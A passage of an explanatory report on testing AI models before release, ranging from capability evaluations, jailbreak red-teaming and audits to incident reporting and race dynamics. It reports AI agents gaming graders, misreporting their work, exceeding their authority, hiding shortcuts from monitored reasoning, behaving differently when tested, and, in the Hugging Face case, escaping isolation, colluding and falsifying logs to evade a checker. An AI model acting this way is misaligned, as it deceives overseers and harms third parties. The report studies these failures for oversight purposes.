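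Most thresholds are descriptions in words, which leaves the company room to interpret them. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, urged Anthropic in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk. Outsiders could check numerical thresholds more easily, but these would be hard to justify while nobody knows how well test scores predict real harm.

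### Capability evaluations

The cheapest way to evaluate a model's capabilities is to ask it exam questions about subjects such as virology or computer security and mark its answers. This measures only knowledge, so evaluators also set practical tasks, such as breaking into a practice network. The most expensive evaluations are experiments in which some people work with the model and others work without it.

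In 2025, Anthropic ran a small experiment of this kind on Claude Opus 4, in which participants drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Participants with only the internet scored 25 per cent on average, while those who also had the model scored 63 per cent. Anthropic could not rule out that the model had crossed the company's threshold, so it released the model with stronger protections. The experiment measured written plans, which are still some way from a weapon, and it had so few participants that the true effect could have been noticeably larger or smaller.

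A low score is reassuring only if the evaluators tried hard to get a high one, a process they call elicitation. They may use a version of the model that doesn't refuse dangerous requests, give it better software tools and let it try repeatedly. A model that succeeds in 10 per cent of independent attempts will succeed at least once in ten attempts about 65 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). A hacker can often make ten attempts in an afternoon and will know when one has worked. Someone trying to grow a virus may lose weeks on each failure, so the single-attempt success rate is more informative for that threat.

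Someone then has to interpret the scores. Google sets alert thresholds below its critical levels as an early warning. In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in Google's older set of cybersecurity tests, enough to reach the alert threshold. It did not solve any of the 13 challenges in a newer, harder set from start to finish, and Google concluded that the model had not reached the critical level. That conclusion was reasonable, but it depended on Google having built the harder tests in time and on its own judgment of which set mattered more.

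Google made a similar kind of judgement about AI research for Argon. It found no significant acceleration of the whole process, although AI was automating some parts of the work with people still involved. The company again decides how much acceleration would count as significant. The biological tests also checked whether Argon could tell it was being tested and whether it was underperforming on purpose, since either would make a low score misleading.

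### Safeguards and conduct

If a model can do something dangerous, the developer has to show that users can't easily get it to do so. Companies train models to refuse harmful requests, run separate programs that screen requests and answers, and close the accounts of people who keep trying. For Argon, Google measured the coverage of these protections, meaning how much of the range of harmful requests they deal with, and their robustness, meaning how well they withstand attacks.

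Red-teamers test robustness by looking for jailbreaks, which are prompts or tricks that get past the system's protections. They nearly always find one, so the useful findings are how long it took and how much it helped the attacker. A jailbreak that works on only one question and garbles the answer matters less than one that works on every question.

Cybersecurity is especially difficult because attackers and defenders make the same requests. Someone who asks a model to find flaws in a hospital's software may intend to repair them or exploit them. Google therefore released Argon in stages. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reported on 1 October that the model went first to a select group of cyber defenders through a scheme called Fairwind. Google said the model had already found a critical vulnerability in software that hospitals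 use worldwide. On 13 October, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced its release to developers, businesses and consumers. The defenders therefore had a head start of about two weeks, which is useful for finding flaws but short for a hospital that has to schedule repairs.

Developers also test what a model does when nobody has asked it for anything harmful. Evaluators give the model an opportunity to misbehave, such as a coding task it can pass by altering the test, and then read the record of what it did. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) reported that Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it, but that in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading.

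Evaluators learn much about a model from the reasoning it writes out before it acts, and a developer can spoil that evidence by accident. Dragan and Popa describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied, by mistake, to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts in that reasoning fell by 61 per cent, but among the shortcuts the model took, the proportion left unmentioned rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning alone would have overestimated how well the training had worked. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

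### What outside testers have found

Developers give some outsiders access before release. Independent external testers assessed Argon on weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. The best-known government tester is Britain's AI Security Institute, which began work in 2023 and tests models by agreement with the companies.

Test results change quickly. In its survey of models released up to October 2025, UK AISI found that leading models completed about half of its apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks, compared with roughly a tenth in early 2024. Its testers also found jailbreaks that worked across a wide range of harmful requests in every system they examined, though the effort required varied a lot. For two models released six months apart, the time that experts needed to get past the biological safeguards rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours. The later safeguards would have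 been much harder for casual users to get past, although determined experts still could.

The cybersecurity figures were soon out of date. In April 2026 the Institute reported on Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had made available only to selected organisations. The model completed 73 per cent of expert-level tasks, none of which any model had managed a year or so earlier. It was also the first to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the Institute estimated would take a person about 20 hours. It succeeded in three attempts out of ten. The practice network had no active defenders, so the result shows what the model could do to a poorly protected company but is weaker evidence about a well-protected one. Developers have since released stronger models.

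Outside tests can lead to fixes. In 2025 the Institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and OpenAI made changes in response. The Institute could not have blocked the product if OpenAI had ignored the reports. Brundage and colleagues write that developers usually grant access through one-off contracts and can strongly influence when outsiders test, what they test and what they publish.

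### Safety cases, from reactors to AI

A safety case is an explicit argument that the test results show a model is safe to release. It starts with a claim, such as "releasing this model will not materially increase the risk of a biological attack", and divides it into smaller claims that evidence can support. The developer might argue that most attackers would get no useful help from the model, that filters would block the rest, and that monitoring would catch anyone who got past the filters.

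Setting out the argument exposes its assumptions. Suppose the filters miss 10 per cent of dangerous requests and the monitoring misses 20 per cent. If the two fail independently, 2 per cent of dangerous requests escape both. But if a disguise that gets a request past the filters also gets it past the monitoring, as many as 10 per cent could escape both. A reviewer who sees both failure rates in a single argument can ask whether anyone has tested the two protections together.

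The method came from nuclear power, after a reactor at Windscale in north-west England caught fire in October 1957 and spread radioactive iodine over the surrounding countryside. Parliament passed a law in 1959 that required civil nuclear operators to obtain a licence, and the operators had to justify the safety of their plants in writing to a new inspectorate. Similar rules later applied to chemical plants, railways and, after the Piper Alpha disaster, offshore platforms.

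A safety case can also be worthless. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. Its safety case, which contractors had finished the year before, should have identified the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the contractors had left 40 per cent of the hazards open and another 30 per cent unclassified, and called the case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people involved had treated the work as paperwork because they assumed that an aircraft that had flown for more than 30 years was safe.

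Unlike AI developers, reactor engineers also have records of thousands of pumps and valves, so they know how often these parts fail. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, explains why Anthropic called its own document of about 60 pages a "risk report" rather than a "safety case". In other fields, the stronger term implies rigorous methods and decades of statistics, and AI safety "is not there yet".

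That document assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4 might deliberately sabotage the work of the people using it. Anthropic (2025) judged the risk of a catastrophe from such sabotage to be very low, and an internal team and METR reviewed the report. The report was a pilot, and no release depended on it. Anthropic finished it in October 2025, five months after releasing the model.

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Hatz argues that comparing the two can be useful even where they differ, because the comparison may show which policies would not transfer. Critics of such comparisons often point out that AI is a general-purpose technology and that experts disagree about its risks. The form of a safety case seems to transfer well to AI, but the confidence that engineers place in safety cases does not,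 at least until AI developers have better evidence to put in them.

### The decision, and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

The company's leaders then decide whether to release the model. Their published frameworks give only a rough idea of what they will do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the frameworks of 12 developers and found their commitments too vague to show what a company would decide or whether it had kept its word. The median score was about 18 per cent. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every point would have scored 54 per cent, so companies could close much of the gap without any new science. Companies can also change their commitments. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute criticised Anthropic for retreating from earlier promises to pause development.

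The clearest case of a test changing a decision came in September 2026. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra at the beginning of the month and planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which could complete more difficult tasks without human help, in October. On 28 September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had cancelled the release. In *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, Zeff (2026) called it a rare case of a major developer dropping a model for safety reasons.

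Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Journal* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more prone to exceed its authority. It did not always tell users truthfully what it had or hadn't done. It also continued tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day, saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The company said it would work instead on the safety of future models, which it expected to be even more capable. It released one of these, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, according to the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* (2026).

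This was pre-deployment analysis in the full sense, since OpenAI had a finished product and a launch date, and a test result stopped the launch. Nobody knows how much deception is acceptable in an AI agent, but OpenAI avoided that question by comparing the model with the one it already sold. The weakness of this approach is that it assumes the existing product is safe enough.

The case is weaker evidence that developers will stop a release when the danger is to other people. Customers don't want an agent that lies about its work or uses their accounts without permission, so OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold the model back. OpenAI gave up less than it might seem, because it had launched GPT-6 Astra only weeks before it cancelled the new model, and GPT-6.2 Astra followed within two months. The public account of the failure comes from OpenAI. The decision was about release to customers,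 and although Jain said the company wanted development to be safe inside OpenAI as well as after launch, cancelling a launch does not by itself stop staff from using a model.

### Four levels of outside auditing

Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026 that independent auditors should check this whole process. Besides testing models, the auditors would get secure access to confidential information, such as training records, internal decisions and interviews with staff, and use it to verify the company's safety and security claims. They would also examine how the company uses models internally, which would cover a model like GPT-6.1 Astra even if it never went on sale.

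Audits differ in how much they can establish, so the proposal grades them by "AI Assurance Level".

| Level | What the auditor can do | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Check claims about a particular system, relying heavily on what the company provides | The best of current practice, and the proposed minimum for frontier AI |
| 2 | See more confidential material, rely less on the company's word and assess risks across the company | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
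| 3 | Take still less on trust and examine more of the company | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Readers could use the grades to judge how much to trust an audit. "An independent auditor found no problems" could describe a week of testing through a public interface or months of work inside the company, and the public usually cannot tell which. By this scale, no auditor can yet rule out that an AI company is deceiving them, as Boeing deceived the FAA staff who were assessing the 737 MAX.

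Auditors need supervision too, particularly if the company they audit pays them. Brundage and colleagues propose disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and the industry. They also want a body to audit the auditors, modeled on the board that Congress created to oversee accounting firms in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal.

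Several of the proposal's many contributors work for organisations that assess AI systems and could gain from more demand for audits. This is a reason to examine the cost closely, though it does not make the idea wrong. Qualified people are already scarce, and according to the proposal, rapid growth could turn auditing into a box-ticking exercise. The contributors hope that insurers and government buyers will create the demand by requiring audits.

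### Impact assessments for systems that decide about people

Tests for dangerous capabilities are irrelevant to simpler software that helps decide who gets a job or a benefit. As with the biased health-risk score, the important questions are which people get wrong results and how they can challenge them.

Since 2020, Canada's federal government has required its departments to assess the risk of automated decision systems before using them. The department completes a questionnaire of about 100 questions called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. Some answers add points for risk, for example if the decision affects people's health or income or is hard to reverse. Others earn points for precautions, such as consulting outsiders or testing the data for bias. The risk score, as a percentage of the maximum, places the system in one of four levels, divided at 25, 50 and 75 per cent. If a department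 earns at least 80 per cent of the points for precautions, its risk score is reduced by 15 per cent. A system that scored 55 per cent would then drop from level III to level II.

That drop matters because the rules get stricter at each level. At levels III and IV a person must make the final decision, and a level IV system also needs approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers. The assessment can therefore change or stop a project. Its main weakness is that the department that wants the system fills in the form. Departments must publish the results, which lets outsiders check the answers, but coverage has been patchy. In 2024 researchers at Western University in Ontario listed 303 automated tools in use across the federal government, but departments had published fewer than 30 assessments. Some of the tools would not have needed one, because they made no decisions about people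 or came into use before the rules applied.

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law that bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. The audit relies on a single measurement, the impact ratio, which the auditor calculates for each sex and for racial and ethnic groups. If a tool selects 30 per cent of male applicants and 24 per cent of female applicants, the ratio for women is 24 ÷ 30, or 0.8. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants that it uses the tool.

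The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although the employer might then face a lawsuit under ordinary discrimination law. The audit is meant to let applicants and regulators see the figures, and it does not measure whether the tool picks good workers.

In a 2024 study by Lucas Wright and colleagues, 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants. The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law, because the law covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An employer with a bad audit result also has a reason to decide that its tool falls outside the law. Wright and colleagues called the outcome "null compliance", since an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the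 employer broke the law or was never subject to it.

The law was still in force in December 2025, when the New York State Comptroller reported on the city's enforcement. The city agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of possible non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 such cases. The agency relied mainly on public complaints and had received two in two years. The low number is not surprising, since applicants may never learn that software was involved if the employer has published nothing.

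## What tests before release miss

A bias audit can't detect bias if the employer never commissions it. Even a test that a developer runs properly can miss a danger, because the model may behave differently outside the test, or somebody may use it in a way the testers never tried. Some AI systems also do harm before anyone has decided whether to release them.

### Models that recognise a test

Frontier models can usually tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell which of 746 records of AI conversations and tasks came from tests (413) and which came from real use (333). A model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random record of real use, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better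 than their predecessors.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found a wider gap. When asked to classify records of its own work, GPT-5.2 labelled as tests at least 98.9 per cent of the records from each group of standard tests, but only 5.38 per cent of ordinary ChatGPT conversations. It relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to put the answer in a file called "solution.py". When it was not asked, its reasoning mentioned a possible test much less often, in 1.2 per cent of cases in one group of tests of its conduct and 26.8 per cent in another.

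A model's ability to recognise a test matters only if it changes how the model behaves. The most striking evidence that it can is in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, by a researcher who writes as peralice (2026). The researcher gave two Anthropic models a task they could pass by cheating, then added a sentence saying that the task measured how agents behave. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while its predecessor's fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. If Fable 5.2 reacts the same way to tests it recognises without being told, those tests could understate its cheating by a factor of about five. The result is tentative, as peralice acknowledges, and this comparison used only one task.

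Other studies have found weaker effects. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 seemed largely able to distinguish tests from real use, but that this had "only modest behavioral effects" so far. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that control robots. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 per cent of the hazardous episodes in which its reasoning showed that it suspected a test, and in 39 per cent of the others. The suspicion may not have caused the difference, since an obviously dangerous task could both look like a test and make a model more careful. In one episode, the model reasoned that it was probably in a test and that the right answer might be to refuse, but it then carried out the dangerous action.

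Researchers can check whether awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour by altering the model's internal signals while it works. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that increasing this awareness in one model cut its self-preservation score from 56.7 to 39.9 per cent. But suppressing the awareness did not raise the score, though it should have if the model had been hiding its usual behaviour. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) reports that such alterations can directly change a model's tendency to refuse requests, so a change in behaviour need not come from awareness of the test.

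Developers' own reports leave it unclear how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos 5.2 linked awareness of a test to some choice the model made in 43 per cent of audit records, up from 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. But Anthropic barely estimated how that awareness changed the model's behaviour, according to cheema, so readers cannot correct the results for it. With an earlier model, Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic left out the full results of one set of tests because the model had so often recognised them (Willison, 2025). The omission was honest, but it left readers with nothing in place of those results.

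Williams and colleagues tried to make the test look like real use. They took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the last reply and had a new model write its own. GPT-5.2 showed signs of suspecting a test in these simulations at rates within a factor of 2.6 of those in real conversations. For kinds of misbehaviour that became at least 1.5 times more or less common after release, the researchers' forecasts were right about the direction of change 84 per cent of the time.

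The method also badly underestimated how often GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for the answer. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the true rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Most of the error came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one, which better engineering might reduce.

### Tools and instructions added later

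A developer can test a model only with the tools and instructions available at the time. Later, the developer or its customers may connect the model to new software, write better instructions or let it make more attempts, all without retraining it.

Even a modest change in how a model is run can affect a decision about safeguards. In February 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had solved 63.7 per cent of 489 real software problems with a simple set of tools, and 70.3 per cent when another program had it make several attempts and chose the best one. If the company's threshold for extra safeguards had been 65 per cent, the two scores would have led to opposite decisions. Anthropic measured both scores before release, but a customer could have built a similar program afterwards, and perhaps a better one.

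Good evaluators try to anticipate such improvements, but they cannot test a model with a tool that nobody has invented. OpenAI's simulations have the same limit because they start from old conversations, and Williams and colleagues warn against relying on them when a model gains substantially new abilities to act. A company can retest its model before connecting it to something important, such as customers' bank accounts, but once it has published the weights, it cannot know what people will connect the model to.

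### Users and products that differ from the test

Many tests leave out the user. In 2025 Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford reported an experiment in which 1,298 people read descriptions of medical problems and decided what was wrong and where to seek help. The AI models identified a relevant condition in about 95 per cent of cases when tested on their own. People who used the same models did so in fewer than 35 per cent, no better than people who used their usual methods, such as a search engine. Some users left out important symptoms, and others did not pick out the right suggestion from the model's reply.

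A medical exam would therefore have been a very misleading measure of how much these models helped the public. The models are now old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. To find out, a developer would have to test them with people who do not already know the answer.

The product may also differ from the version that evaluators tested. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) compared models that programmers reach through a direct connection with the same models in a chatbot. When the researchers repeated a test of common-sense reasoning, GPT-5.4 Thinking was 95.9 per cent consistent through the direct connection and 77.5 per cent in the chatbot. The difference was much smaller on most other tests. Still, a safety result from one version may not apply to the other.

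### Averages and rare failures

A high average can hide failures that matter to the person who depends on the system. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The Google researchers who built it arranged the questions in groups of four similar ones and gave them to 18 models. The best five answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8 per cent when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and similar questions.

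Small error rates add up when a task has many steps. If a model gets each step right 97 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete 20 steps without a mistake only about 54 per cent of the time (0.97²⁰). In practice errors cluster, and 73 per cent of the wrong answers in the Google test involved visual perception. The average error rate is therefore too low for a product that reads X-rays and too high for one that handles only text. The test also overstates how often models fail at simple tasks, because the researchers built it from questions that at least one model had got wrong.

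Results from real work support the same conclusion. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI, a research organisation, gave six models tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for an employee, not even the two at the top of its index of AI capabilities.

The worst failures may be too rare to appear in any test of practical size. If a model fails catastrophically once in 10 million conversations, a random sample of one million has only about a 10 per cent chance of including a case. With 800 million weekly users, as ChatGPT had in late 2025, one conversation per user each week would produce about 80 cases a week. Red-teaming remains useful because testers can improve their chances by choosing more of the conversations that seem risky, but they have to guess correctly what a risky conversation looks like.

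### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, a safety test led to harm. OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its agents could exploit software flaws. It meant to keep the agents isolated, but they found ways to contact one another and reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. California later sued OpenAI over the incident.

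OpenAI let two METR staff members and a researcher from another safety group, Redwood Research, investigate on its premises for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Some acted as organisers and assigned work to others. Together the agents did things that none could have done alone, so a score for one agent would have been a poor guide to what hundreds of them could do.

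The agents were trying to pass their test. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs cannot be exploited in the way the task requires. Agents with impossible tasks looked for a way to fool the automated scorer. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. They recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task. They had already worked out how to produce the required answers, but believed that the scorer would read the records of their work and disqualify any agent that had cheated. They broke into Hugging Face to get round this check, which OpenAI had not in fact included.

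There had been warnings. OpenAI later disclosed that agents had used unauthorised message boards during training since May. On 26 June an agent gained administrator access to an internal system, and on 4 July the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI paused some tests, fixed the flaw that had let the agents in, and approved a restart on 7 July. Agents were exchanging messages again by the next day, as the fix had closed one route but had not made them less likely to look for another.

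### What METR could not establish

The questions OpenAI agreed to did not cover the earlier incidents in training, a later breach of OpenAI's own systems, or whether the company's safeguards and planned fixes were adequate. METR also did not investigate how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the published findings. METR stated that it had removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted.

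The investigators could not run new experiments on the model behind about 95 per cent of the agents, because OpenAI had locked it away after the incident. The investigators had records of a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the message board. The agents had studied how to falsify these records, and more than 7 per cent contained small falsifications. METR found no sign that the agents had hidden anything important, but could not rule it out.

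The records also contained far too much for three people to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the remaining 5 per cent of the agents. It made mistakes that they sometimes took a long time to notice, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents whose records it was reading. METR saw no evidence that the model had lied about the agents, but was not confident of detecting a lie.

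An air accident investigator would not accept such terms from an airline. A reader commenting on the *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong made the same comparison, and wanted a law to require access like the NTSB's after sufficiently serious incidents. Another problem with investigating by invitation, which METR acknowledged, is that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again. METR said this had affected some decisions about drafting and redaction, though it stood by its conclusions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigators to trace misbehaviour back to particular training runs and check whether the developer's remedies would work, which could take weeks or months.

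Even this limited investigation produced knowledge that no earlier test had. ExploitGym could have measured how well OpenAI's agents exploited software, but it could not have shown that hundreds of them would cooperate to attack another company to improve their scores. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity, called the attack a major warning shot in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. Other developers could learn from such disclosures. Anthropic raised its own estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

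### Checks before testing and internal use

OpenAI told METR that the main model in the attack was a research model, not intended for production. A rule that applied only when a company sold a model would not have covered it. The agent that breached the Australian Medicare portal was also internal. Companies need to analyse the risks before they let a model act on systems connected to the outside world, even if they call it a test.

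A pre-deployment analysis would cover the test as well as the model. Before starting tens of thousands of agents on hacking tasks, a company could check that the tasks are possible, that the agents cannot reach each other or anyone else's computers, and that somebody is watching and can stop them. Removing the impossible tasks would have been an easy precaution but an incomplete one, because agents will also meet impossible tasks in ordinary work.

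When a company tests an agent for internal use, running it on real systems may cause the damage that the test was meant to predict, but an artificial system may be too crude to be informative. Williams and colleagues tried a compromise with about 120,000 records of coding work by OpenAI's staff. A new model carried out the work while another model imitated the responses of the real systems, using the original records and copies of the code. A third model then compared real and simulated sessions. It mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

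Companies can therefore test agents on realistic work before trusting them with real systems. A test would be most useful when a new agent does something very different from its predecessors, but the imitation is least reliable then because the old records give little idea of how the systems would respond.

### Reporting harm after release

If tests will always miss something, somebody needs to collect evidence of what they miss. Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025) argues that the most serious risks of advanced AI often appear only after deployment, when most of the information is privately held. It cites social media, where companies had no duty to monitor or report harms systematically and policymakers knew little until there was a crisis. It proposes adverse event reporting, which medicine and transport have used for decades.

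Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, describe how this could work for AI. They would require developers to report a short list of severe events, and would add to the list with experience. A duty that is too broad would bury serious reports under trivial ones. The duty should depend on what happened, whether or not the model was on sale, so that it covers a case like Hugging Face.

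| Who reports | What they report | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Severe events, such as safety-critical failures, unexpected malicious behaviour and security breaches | Compulsory |
| Businesses that use AI or build products with it | Less severe harms and failures | Voluntary |
| Individual users | Harms and failures they experience | Voluntary |

The reports would go to existing authorities where possible. In the United States, reports of faults in AI medical devices would go to the FDA, and reports of faults in aviation would go to the confidential system that NASA runs. A central office or a team drawn from several agencies could coordinate the reports. Such a body would matter most for general chatbots, since no existing regulator is obviously responsible when one encourages a user's delusions.

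Other fields have short reporting deadlines. European law gives organisations 72 hours to report a personal data breach, and American rules have required developers of automated driving systems to report accidents within a day. Under a 72-hour rule, OpenAI would have had to report the Medicare breach by 15 August, nearly four weeks before it did.

People also need a reason to report. Gailmard and colleagues suggest legal protection for those who do, like the protection pilots have when they admit a mistake. They would combine this with penalties or other pressure on developers, because purely voluntary systems tend to miss many events.

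Reporting still depends on someone noticing a harm and suspecting the product, which doctors rarely did with Vioxx. If a chatbot slowly makes someone more isolated, that person may never think to report it. Reports also leave out the times when nothing went wrong, so fifty reports about a model could mean that it is dangerous or only that many people use it. Developers can fill some of these gaps by examining samples of real conversations after release, as Williams and colleagues did, because this doesn't rely on users to complain.

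### Could reporting replace testing?

If real use is so much more informative, a government might drop testing and require companies to report harm quickly. The OpenAI forecasts give this idea some support, because the previous model's record in real use predicted GPT-5.4's behaviour about as well as an elaborate test did. Williams and colleagues compared their simulation with a much simpler forecast, which assumed that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as its predecessor had in real use. The simulation did better on 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average accuracy was no better.

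The simple forecast worked because the two models were similar in many ways. Where the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation did better than the simple forecast in 8 of 11 cases. Testing is therefore most valuable when a new model differs from the old one, which is also when a company has most reason to worry.

Reporting also requires somebody to be harmed first, which is acceptable for a program that drafts emails but not for a model that might help people make biological weapons. Gailmard and colleagues want reporting and testing to improve each other, and do not claim that reporting could replace testing. The simulations follow this approach, using real conversations to build the test and real results to correct it.

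### Control before development

One could also draw the opposite conclusion from Hugging Face, that testing a finished model comes too late and governments should control AI before anyone builds it. Some of the trouble did begin in training. One researcher noted that OpenAI had trained its agents to work together in certain cases, which might explain why they cooperated so readily. If so, reviewers of the training plan might have noticed the risk before the model existed, but METR did not investigate this.

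A regulator deciding at that stage would have no model to test and could only predict what training would produce, which even developers often get wrong. Refusing permission on such weak evidence would block many harmless projects, and an approval would give little assurance that the finished model was safe.

Some safeguards can be inspected before training starts, such as the barriers between agents and outside networks, the monitoring, and the plan for stopping an agent that misbehaves. Governments already inspect the buildings and procedures of laboratories that handle dangerous viruses, without having to predict the result of every experiment. For AI, such checks would make sense for the few companies that train frontier models, but would be excessive for a student training a small model on a laptop.

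A further check would have been most useful in the first week of July, when OpenAI knew that agents had broken into one of its own systems. It paused some of its tests for a few days and dealt with the flaw. A rule could have required the company to find out why the agents had behaved that way before it restarted the tests. That might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but it could also have stopped the work for weeks or months, based on METR's estimate of how long a full investigation takes.

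## Commercial and competitive pressure against testing first

A company that stops work for months to investigate its agents gives its rivals time to catch up. Stuart Russell described this pressure as a prisoner's dilemma. A small game with made-up numbers shows how strong the pressure is and what would weaken it.

### A game between two firms

Two firms, A and B, are about to release competing AI models into a market worth 100. If they release together, they get 50 each. Otherwise the first to release gets 70 and the second gets 30. Testing costs a firm 5 and delays its release. A firm that skips testing pays 10 on average for the harm its model does. Each firm has to choose whether to test without knowing what the other will do. In each cell of the table, firm A's profit comes first.

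| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | 45, 45 | 25, 60 |
| A skips | 60, 25 | 40, 40 |

If B tests, A earns 45 by testing and 60 by skipping. If B skips, A earns 25 by testing and 40 by skipping. A earns 15 more by skipping in either case, and B faces the same choice. Both therefore skip and earn 40 each, although each would have earned 45 if both had tested.

Most of the pressure against testing comes from the race for customers, because the test itself costs only 5. A firm with no rival would not lose customers by waiting, so it would test whenever it expected to pay more than 5 for harm. With a rival, releasing earlier is worth another 20, so the firm tests only if it expects to pay more than 25. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, describes the same mechanism. A company that cuts its safety testing improves its own expected position and worsens its competitors',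 which puts pressure on them to cut theirs.

Now suppose the firm has to pay 30 for the harm from an untested model instead of 10. It earns 45 by testing and 40 by skipping the test if its rival tests, and 25 by testing and 20 by skipping if its rival skips. Testing is now the better choice whatever the rival does. If each untested model does harm worth 60, the firm now bears half the harm instead of a sixth. Testing benefits society whether the firm pays 10 or 30, since it costs 5 and prevents harm worth 60, but firms often bear only a small share of the harm because victims don't sue or the firm can't pay.

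Both firms would also test if the head start were smaller. With 54 for the first firm and 46 for the second, testing would be the better choice for each, even with the original bill of 10. Easy switching between chatbots therefore reduces the pressure to skip testing, and long contracts increase it. A law requiring both firms to test would raise each one's profit from 40 to 45, so both firms might support it.

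Firms that expect to compete repeatedly might test even if no law requires it. If A skips testing once, B can punish it by skipping in every later round. A then gains 15 once and loses 5 in each round that follows, so A does better by testing if the chance of another round is at least 75 per cent. This only works if each firm can tell whether the other has tested, and it is harder with ten firms than with two.

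Companies may also overestimate what they would gain by winning the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most tasks. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) says that the case for racing treats the contest as a prisoner's dilemma. The paper argues that racing is not in a company's own interest, because it makes opponents more likely to race, increases the danger to everyone, and may bring smaller gains than the company hopes.

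### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a more extreme contest, in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster.

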